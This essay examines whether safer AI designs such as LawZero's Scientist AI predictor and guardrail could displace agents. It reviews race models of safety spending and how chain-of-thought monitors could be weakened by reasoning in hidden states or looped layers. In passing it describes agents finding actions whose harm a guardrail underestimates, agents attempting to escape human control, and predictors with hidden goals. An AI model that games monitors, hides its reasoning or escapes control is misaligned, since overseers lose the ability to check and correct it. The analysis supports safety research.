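The scaffold handles everything that resembles an action, including the decision to release an answer. Before releasing one, it gets two more estimates from the predictor: the probability of a given harm if the answer is released, and the probability of the same harm if it isn't. If releasing the answer would raise the probability too much, the scaffold withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, but also a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

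The July paper measures the increase in log-odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, releasing the toxin answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, raising the log-odds by 3.7. A harmless-looking answer might raise the chance from 1 to 1.05 per cent, raising the log-odds by 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the scaffold would block the first answer and release the second.

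But small increases can add up. If a hundred such answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds of the same disaster, its probability would rise from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent, even though every answer had passed the check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. Their argument requires the whole series of released answers to be acceptably safe when the predictor is perfectly honest, and developers would have to establish this separately for each use.

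### What the theorem proves

The central result concerns predictors that are still imperfect, as every real one will be. It counts a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with giving no answers at all. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

(This *C* is unrelated to the cost of switching in the rule of choice.) To find *R*, one sorts randomly initialised predictors into groups whose members have about the same training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If *C* were a billion, the bound would be 1, so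 the theorem would not limit the risk.

The proof takes only a few lines if we assume that *C* exists, so the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that *R* and *C* are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal about consequences, so there is no particular reason to expect it to favour the few dangerous predictors.

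The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes in neural networks often have a common cause. If the predictor had learned to underrate one kind of manipulative remark, that single fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous predictors might be closer to 1 per cent than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in an appendix. Dangerous predictors could stop being rare, they note, if the relevant errors barely affect the training score.

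Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding a lot of them would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that someone builds on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting. It measures safety against what the data support, which may differ from the truth. An honest predictor trained on everything chemists knew in 1930 might well have rated CFCs as safe. The paper also gives no finished method for converting raw text into records, only a list of what the conversion must achieve.

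### First a guardrail, then an agent

When critics objected that people want agents, Bengio replied with a two-step plan. First, companies would attach the predictor to their existing agents. It would estimate the probability that each action would cause harm before the agent took it, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. Owners of agents would give up little, so they should be fairly easy to persuade. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, suggested that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed. Bengio agreed, but thinks a guardrail could be less capable than the agent and need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm.

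A guardrail does not displace agents. It is what Sandbrink and colleagues call a safety technology, like carbon capture at a power plant, and it might even help to sell agents by making them more acceptable. Bengio argues for starting with a guardrail because it would reduce the danger while researchers develop the substitute.

The substitute would be an agent built from the same predictor. The system would estimate each possible action's probability of achieving the user's goal and of causing harm, then choose accordingly. A clever agent could learn to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's rules. Bengio proposes training both functions together in one network so that developers can stop the agent from favouring actions where the harm estimate is unreliable. He says that similar mathematics will give this agent similar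 guarantees, but the July paper leaves its safety to future work.

| Version | How developers would make it | Does the July theorem cover it? | What it could displace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early guardrail | Fine-tune an existing model, or train a small one | Not if they start from an existing model | Other monitoring systems |
| Full predictor | Train a large model from scratch | Yes, if the assumptions hold | Agents used for forecasting and research |
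| Agent | Extend the full predictor | No | Agents in general |

### Would the safer design be weaker?

Most of the safer technologies in the historical cases had an obvious drawback, but Bengio hopes Scientist AI will have almost none. According to the interview, developers could keep the same raw data, the same kinds of neural network and the same basic method of adjusting them, and would change only the training objective and the way they present the data. Improvements that companies make to their own models, such as those in memory, would therefore carry over to Scientist AI. R-12 had a similar advantage over carbon dioxide, because manufacturers could use it in machines much like the ones they already made.

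Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a conventional model with the same data and computing power, because its reasoning steps would have to be consistent with one another and a model that captures causes should cope better when circumstances change. Bengio and colleagues also argue that labelling the data removes no information, so a good predictor could in principle reproduce the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model, though they have not tested this.

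Wiblin asked why, if the design is better, companies aren't already investing heavily in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing systems. His answer was fair in April but became weaker once the paper came out in July.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This reasonably summarises the theory, in which the same training pushes the predictor towards accurate answers and away from coordinated deception. But accuracy is only part of what a user wants from an agent. Suppose an agent can choose between a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of harm, and another with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 0.5 per cent chance of harm.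 An agent without a guardrail would take the first plan. If a guardrail allows at most a 1 per cent chance of harm, the agent must take the second, and the user gives up 10 percentage points of success even if every estimate is perfect.

The predictor may also be worse at practical tasks. Wiblin noted that earlier models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page until developers gave them a lot of extra training. Bengio would have the predictor learn such skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. This might work, but companies now train agents by having them practise the real task and rewarding them for success, and the predictor would have to learn without that.

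If the penalty proves small, the first view of displacement predicts that companies will switch. Bengio agrees, saying that companies take risks because they know of no way to be both safe and competitive, and that most would use such a method if they had one. He also thinks governments would find it easier to regulate dangerous agents once a safe alternative existed, as they did with CFCs in aerosols. Liability could help too. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. A company that has to pay for the damage its agents do has a larger *h*, and therefore more reason to accept a penalty.

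### What LawZero has built

The case is still almost entirely theoretical. The July paper contains no experiments. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November 2026, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. LawZero has planned the guardrail since its launch, when Fortune (2025) described a system that would give probabilities instead of definite answers.

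Bengio described two sets of planned experiments in April. In one, researchers would train small models with fewer than 10 billion adjustable numbers from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would take a large existing model and continue its training with the new objective. The second approach is much cheaper and would produce a more capable system, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. Bengio hopes deception will fall steadily as the extra training continues, with no loss of ability.

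That loss is hard to measure. LawZero's researchers found that most openly available models score lower on benchmarks after a little extra training on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training could therefore reflect either a real loss of performance or the loss of an artificial advantage from that tuning.

In July, LawZero had about 40 staff and announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components (LawZero, 2026). A full-scale version would cost billions of dollars, and critics doubt it could arrive in time. LawZero has not settled on a final product. One of its vice-presidents, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin that AI companies might build its methods into their own models, or that LawZero might eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT and Claude.

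LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, said the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's. That would be a welcome form of the sailing ship effect, in which the threat of a rival makes the established technology safer rather than just faster.

### Proofs of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of assurance, which requires a mathematical model of the world the AI will affect, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour will lead only to those outcomes. The proof may instead show that the probability of harm is below some limit. An AI that controlled a power grid, for instance, might have to come with a proof that it will never overload a line. The AI could be an opaque neural network, because people would rely on the proof.

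Bengio co-wrote the paper but now stresses a weakness of the approach. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that proving safety requires a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and that nobody can write one for matters involving people and society. Scientist AI would instead use descriptions of harm in ordinary language and become more cautious when a description is ambiguous. A formula might work for a power-grid controller, since engineers already describe grids mathematically, but a general office assistant would be much harder to cover. In April 2026, Bengio still thought the approach needed a complete redesign of AI and that many fundamental questions remained open.

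### Narrow tools

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a collection of specialised AI services could provide everything people want from a general agent. Each service would have a limited task and no long-term goals. One might design a drug, for example, and another might check the design. Drexler thought this would be a natural way for AI to develop, because engineers usually build systems from parts that do particular jobs.

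In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A tool could have only one or two of these properties and still be very useful. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does little else. Aguirre wants governments to insist on such tools, through limits on computing power and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties.

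Drexler's argument resembles the first view of displacement, and Aguirre's resembles the second. By 2026 the market had not developed as Drexler hoped. Narrow tools were common, but as Bengio said in April, the world was demanding and building agents. General agents can also use narrow tools, so the spread of these tools alone doesn't show that they are displacing agents. Governments had not imposed the limits Aguirre wanted.

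### Simple models in high-stakes fields

The best evidence that people will choose a less sophisticated AI comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper draws on a survey of about 50 systems that help institutions make decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most use decades-old statistical methods, with a few hand-picked factors and a formula that people can read. More complex methods are rare, and the survey found none of the kind behind modern language models.

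Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to test a complicated model in every situation that might arise. Their example is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One factor it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes predicted cases that doctors already suspected.

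The survey suggests that institutions will forgo a more advanced model when mistakes have serious consequences and they may have to explain their decisions. But they may not be giving up much. Reoffending is hard to predict by any method, and complex models often do little better than simple ones at such tasks, so *V* is small. These institutions were also already using simple models and chose not to adopt a newer, less transparent technology, whereas Scientist AI would have to displace agents that companies already use.

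## The case that a safer but weaker kind of AI would lose or be absorbed

Hospitals and courts that keep using simple statistical models are declining to adopt something new, whereas companies that already use agents would have to give them up. Many people doubt that companies would do this for a system that only makes predictions. A safer design could lose because agents are more useful or because its developer falls behind competitors. Companies could also adopt it as an add-on that helps them sell more agents.

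### Why tools might turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), considered a proposal much like Bengio's original one, to build AI that only answers questions and let people decide what to do with the answers. The standard example was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of tool AI, thought tools and agents differed by one instruction. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then displays that action while an agent carries it out.

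Gwern expected agents to win partly because people are slow. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time, a principle that engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person needs a minute to approve each step of a task:

| AI's time per step | Total per step with approval | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|
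| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 2 times |
| 6 seconds | 66 seconds | 11 times |
| 0.6 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 101 times |

The better the AI, the greater the disadvantage of keeping a person involved. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm can't use many human checks without falling behind, so losses can mount before anyone finds the fault. People may also stop contributing much. At first, grandmasters who played chess with computer help chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 many games were decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

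Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. For example, finding a material's melting point to within a degree, when it could be anywhere between 0 and 1,000 °C, takes on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if each test is at the middle of the remaining range. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, reached professional level by imitating human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself and learning from the results. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

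The argument about speed is a serious problem for any plan that relies on human approval, but less so for Scientist AI, because an automatic guardrail could check an action in about the time an agent takes to propose it. The argument about learning is harder to answer, because Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of past data and its training could not reward it for the results of its answers. Separate software could choose experiments and record what happened, but somebody would then have to make that software safe.

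Many of Gwern's examples are much less worrying, though, because they involve choices that don't give a system a goal in the outside world. They include networks that choose which part of an input to focus on, or how long to work on a hard question. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network and could make the same choices.

### What companies sold in 2025 and 2026

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and run software over many steps, and Bengio agrees that the world is demanding agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that AI companies make their systems more agent-like because users want it and it makes business sense.

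In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 47 per cent of developers reported using AI tools every day. That figure overstates the use of agents because it includes tools that only suggest the next line of code.

The forecast about learning has only partly held up. Companies still start with pretraining, which is how Gwern's tools would learn, and then add reinforcement learning, so the most capable agents are still partly tools. This is encouraging for Bengio, who wants to keep training models to predict, but change what they predict. It also shows how easily a company can turn a predictor into an agent.

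Gwern conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. But the pressure to use them would remain, and it would be strongest in markets and wars, where a slower competitor loses.

### Safety spending in a race

Even a company that wanted to build a safer system might feel that competition prevented it. Several recent works, including *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is quicker to build without regard for safety. That paper concludes that the most careless developers may therefore be the first to reach even more powerful systems.

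Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). The resulting performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent θ is the safety tax. A more capable system is harder to make safe if θ is positive and easier if θ is negative. Jensen and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a product with little or no tax, because hardly anyone would buy one that was fast but unsafe.

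A developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the total performance of all the developers. Its chance of not causing a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is its safety. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so the chance of no disaster is the product of all the developers' chances of not causing one. If two developers have performance of 30 and 10, their chances of winning are 75 and 25 per cent. If each has a safety of 9, each has a 90 per cent chance of not causing a disaster, and the chance that neither causes one is 81 per cent. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses *d*.

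Cheaper computing lets developers buy more of both performance and safety. If a developer doubles its inputs to both, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it.

One might expect developers to neglect safety in the second case, but the formulas imply that they spend a larger share on it. Take two identical developers with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1.5 and *d* = 1. Solving for the point where neither gains by changing its spending gives, for two prices of computing:

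| | Expensive computing | Computing about 2,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending that goes to safety | 33% | 75% |
| Chance that neither causes a disaster | 91% | 83% |

The developers spend more on safety because their systems have become more dangerous, but not enough to offset the added danger. A growing safety budget is therefore poor evidence that the systems are becoming safer.

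Under the same rule for winning, a developer that switches to a safer system performing 20 per cent worse becomes less likely to win. Against one equal rival, its chance falls from 50 to 44 per cent. Against four, it falls from 20 to 17 per cent, a larger proportional loss. These losses matter so much because the model has a single prize and only relative performance decides who gets it. The penalty would be smaller in a market where several companies can prosper, or where customers pay extra for safety.

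Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies, which bear on whether governments should fund a safer developer. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, because rivals cut corners on safety to keep up. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than the others often reduces safety. The exception is a developer that cares only about safety and doesn't value performance for its own sake, which is a fair description of what LawZero aims to be.

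These findings are patterns seen when the model was solved on a computer for many combinations of values, and they have not been proven to hold in general. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better than simply changing the price of computing.

### How the number of competitors matters

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, asked whether it is safer to have few developers or many. In their model too, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms split a fixed total of resources, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

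The economists explained in an article by their school, UChicago Harris (2026), that the result depends on two assumptions: that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, and that a catastrophe would hurt all of them, including any that had dropped out. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

For example, suppose three equal firms are in a race. The winner gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm, racing or not, loses 40 if there is one. With all three racing, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent, so each firm expects (1/3 × 0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = −9.7. If one firm leaves, the risk falls to 25 per cent, but that firm can no longer win, so it expects −(0.25 × 40) = −10. Each firm therefore stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody raced.

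Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because they spend some of the money on safety, but increases the risk when there are many. More hopefully, UChicago Harris reports that if one firm makes a believable promise to go slowly, its competitors slow down too, and that a public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect on private projects.

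Other models give different results on some of these points. In an earlier model of competition for a prize, Polborn (2025) found that additional players make everyone less reckless, and that the danger comes from having at least two players. Polborn contributed to both conclusions, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the details of the contest.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs develop AI that can outperform top human experts. With three labs and illustrative assumptions, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the labs all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. The 75 per cent is an input to the model, not an estimate of the real danger.

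Gan is less optimistic than the Chicago economists about one lab acting alone. When one of several equal labs slows down a little, its rivals also slow down only if the prize for leadership is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps whether or not it leads. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and if it is smaller, the rivals speed up. One lab that adopts a safer but slower design would therefore reduce the risk much less than a rule requiring every lab to adopt it.

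The threat of a disaster may not restrain developers if each one faces the same risk whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which this risk appears in every player's calculation and cancels out, so a larger catastrophe doesn't deter racing. This seems too strong as a general rule. In the models of Jensen and Gan, a developer's own choices change the risk, so the developer has some reason to be careful, though less than society would want.

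All these arguments depend on the assumption that racing benefits the individual developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, however, that countries and other rivals overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing provokes their opponents to race as well. If that is right, some developers are wrong to race, and better information might lead them to accept a loss of performance that they would refuse in the race models.

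### Money and time

LawZero would be a small competitor in any such race. According to Wiblin, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the spring of 2026, but a full-scale model would cost billions. In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will help pay for computing infrastructure in Canada, a larger research team and an office in Berlin.

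This is several times what LawZero had before, but still well short of a billion US dollars. Its commercial rivals can also pay for new models out of sales. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. As Todd points out, more revenue buys more computing power, which allows better models, which bring in more revenue. This is a case of increasing returns, and LawZero has no comparable product to sell.

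The gap matters less for an early guardrail, which LawZero could base on an existing model, than for the full predictor.

Time may be scarcer than money, because AI companies now use AI in their own research, which could speed them up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. If, for example, AI doubled the speed of a company's research and LawZero took two years to build a full predictor, the company would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in four years.

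A speed-up at one company wouldn't show that the whole field had accelerated by the same amount. Much of what the leading companies discover could also help LawZero, since Scientist AI would use similar networks and data, and LawZero could use AI to speed up its own research. But Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is not to use an AI they can't trust to design the next one. If LawZero follows the same advice, it will have to do without some of the help that is speeding up its rivals.

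Bengio answers the objection about time by arguing that the stakes and the lack of a better plan justify trying, even without a guarantee of success. This is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't make displacement more likely.

### Would a company that is behind switch?

The leading companies have far more money than LawZero, so they could close the gap themselves by adopting its method. Bengio told Wiblin that they are short of attention more than money, because the fight for short-term survival keeps them focused on small improvements. A different method would require new code and take people away from that work.

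A leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the idea failed. Wiblin suggested that a company already far behind might be more willing to try it, because it has less to lose and could leap ahead if the idea worked. Bengio found this plausible, but neither of them named a company that might do it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that switching has a 20 per cent chance of success:

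| | Chance of winning now | If the switch works | If it fails | Average chance after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 50% | 70% | 30% | 38% |
| Laggard | 5% | 40% | 1% | 8.8% |

Betting on a safer but weaker kind of AI makes sense for a laggard but not for the leader. If the laggard succeeded, its success would matter more than its small market share suggests, because the leaders would have a commercial reason to copy it. Light-water reactors had no such challenger in the 1960s, when most rival designs failed in their first demonstrations.

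But this bet succeeds only if Scientist AI turns out to be more capable than ordinary models, or at least cheaper. If it is only safer, a company that is already behind would fall further behind by adopting it. That company could also gamble in other ways, including by spending less on safety. According to Jensen's summary, a race can be especially dangerous when the leader has only a small advantage, because those just behind may cut back on safety to catch up.

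### A guardrail that helps to sell agents

Bengio's first step is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for existing agents, which companies would adopt much more willingly than a replacement for them. A sceptic can reply that a guardrail would complement agents and so increase demand for them, when the aim was to find a substitute.

A bank that won't let an AI agent move money might allow it if a trusted monitor checked every payment, and an insurer that refuses to cover damage by agents might start to cover it. The bank would then use agents for work that people or simpler software had done. The monitor could sell well without displacing any agents. It might even delay a safer substitute for them, since customers who feel safe have less reason to pay for one. Cinemas with fireproof booths similarly had little reason to give up nitrate film.

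Companies could also absorb the predictor itself. Bengio's planned agent would query the predictor about harm as well as about the user's goal, but a developer in a hurry could leave out the query about harm and still benefit from an accurate predictor, without the intended protection. Bengio acknowledges that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to fend for itself.

A guardrail can reduce total harm even if the sceptic is right that it increases the use of agents. As with the miners' lamp, total harm rises only if use grows by more than enough to offset the fall in harm per use. If a guardrail prevented 90 per cent of the harm per use, companies would have to use agents ten times as much before total harm returned to its old level.

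Gan's model partly supports this reply, though in it the labs respond to greater safety with faster research instead of more use. Making each unit of safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old speed. But they race faster because racing is now safer, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Requiring every lab to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk to 54 per cent, even though the labs then race as fast as they can.

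Gan draws a similar conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such audits can lower the risk by increasing work on safety, but they do not slow the race. A guardrail that every company adopted would probably have much the same effect.

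The reply is weaker if the guardrail prevents common accidents better than rare disasters. Suppose it stops 95 per cent of ordinary failures, such as deleted files and mistaken payments, but only 20 per cent of attempts by an agent to escape human control. If the use of agents doubles because customers see the first figure, ordinary harm falls to 10 per cent of its old level (0.05 × 2), but the expected number of successful escapes rises to 160 per cent (0.8 × 2).

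Bengio designed Scientist AI with rare disasters in mind. But its guarantee doesn't cover unintentional errors about what an agent is planning. Companies are likely to start by buying an early guardrail based on an existing model, which would lack the guarantee and so offer the least assurance against the failures that matter most.

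## Readable reasoning in language models as a present-day test

Leading language models usually work through a hard task in ordinary words, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. As a simple guardrail, companies already use a second model that can read an agent's chain of thought and raise an alarm. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes this kind of check as typical. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it can catch far more misbehaviour than checking actions and outputs alone.

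Readable reasoning depends on a design choice that companies could reverse. A model can pass strings of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next instead of words. The numbers may carry more information, but nobody can read them directly. Unlike the safer technology in most of the historical cases, which had to displace a dangerous incumbent, readable reasoning is already in use and may be displaced.

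The rule of choice therefore runs the other way. A company abandons readable reasoning if the performance it would gain (*V*) exceeds the harm to itself (*h*), any sanction (*t*) and the cost of switching (*C*) put together:

*V* > *h* + *t* + *C*.

The cost of switching, which held back AES for years, now protects the safer option.

### How a model reasons without words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on them. The list from the top layer is the *hidden state*. An ordinary model uses it to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

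When a language model picks a token, it discards most of its hidden state. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden state has 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each. A token carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state takes up 64,000, nearly 4,000 times as many. No model can make good use of all 64,000 bits, so this ratio greatly overstates the advantage of passing on the hidden state instead of a token.

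In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state straight back in as its next input, without first converting it to a token. They trained the model in stages, replacing more and more of the written reasoning steps with hidden states, though it still wrote its final answer in words. They found that one hidden state could represent several possible next steps, so the model could explore them together instead of committing to one as a written chain would. Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of searching.

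Later methods vary the idea. SoftThinking, described in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), feeds back a weighted mixture of tokens. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, its next input is 0.6 times the numbers that represent "left" plus 0.4 times the numbers that represent "right". CODI trains a model to match the hidden states of a second model that reasons in words. Much of this work uses small models. For instance, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests Coconut and CODI on the 2019 model GPT-2 and on two newer models with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

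A milder design, the *looped transformer*, has come closer to commercial use. It passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before choosing a token, a technique also called recurrent depth. The model can still write out a chain of thought, but it does more computation between tokens.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to compare such designs. The measure, which builds on work at Google DeepMind, estimates how long a chain of calculations a model can perform without writing anything down. A simplified version just counts layers. For an invented model with 60 of them:

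| Design | Layers in a row with nothing written |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 |
| Looped, with the middle 40 layers run three times | 20 + 120 = 140 |
| Coconut, with 100 passes before the first word | 6,000 |

### The gain at equal cost

Looped models look very good compared with ordinary models of the same size. *Tying the Loop* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which a small stack of layers, run several times, did almost as well on reasoning tasks as a stack several times as deep. Looping did not help models store more facts, but it preserved or improved their ability to combine them. One looped model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion.

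But a layer uses computing power every time the model runs it. *SMELT* (2026) points out that most earlier studies matched the number of parameters and let the looped model do more computing, so any advantage it showed could have come from the extra computing rather than a better design.

Fairer tests give mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares a looped model with an ordinary one about twice its size, trained with equal computing power. The looped model tied on reasoning tasks, although it needed more computing power to produce each answer, and it did worse overall. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that extra computing power usually helps more when developers use it to add parameters than to add loops. But their own 20-billion-parameter looped model, Loopie, substantially outperformed ordinary models with the same training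 budget.

Loopie runs its layers only twice. *SMELT* also found that two loops worked best, and cites separate tests on models of 6 billion and 20 billion parameters with the same result. If this holds for the largest models, competition alone would push companies towards a little unwritten reasoning, and a model would still need words for long problems. Coconut's method would hide much more of the reasoning, but the evidence for it comes from much smaller models.

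### What OpenAI did with Astra

At least one leading model seems to use looping. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model and would make it show less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, says the technique is recurrent depth in part of the network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

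According to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed the report. The company conceded that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was unintentional. The disagreement seems to be mostly about how looping affects the written reasoning and less about whether OpenAI used looping.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, doubts that looping is especially to blame, because reusing layers does not in itself suppress written reasoning and a larger ordinary model would also need fewer written steps. He is right for a given depth, but adding layers makes a model more expensive to train, whereas a developer may be able to add loops to a finished design fairly cheaply. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did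 not. No leading company is known to have gone as far as Coconut.

### Promises and rules

Pachocki had helped to write the best-known warning on the subject, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), which described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity. Its many co-authors included Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. They argued in part that a model cannot do a sufficiently hard task without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) repeats this point and warns that the benefit could be lost through changes in training or a move to reasoning in numbers instead of words.

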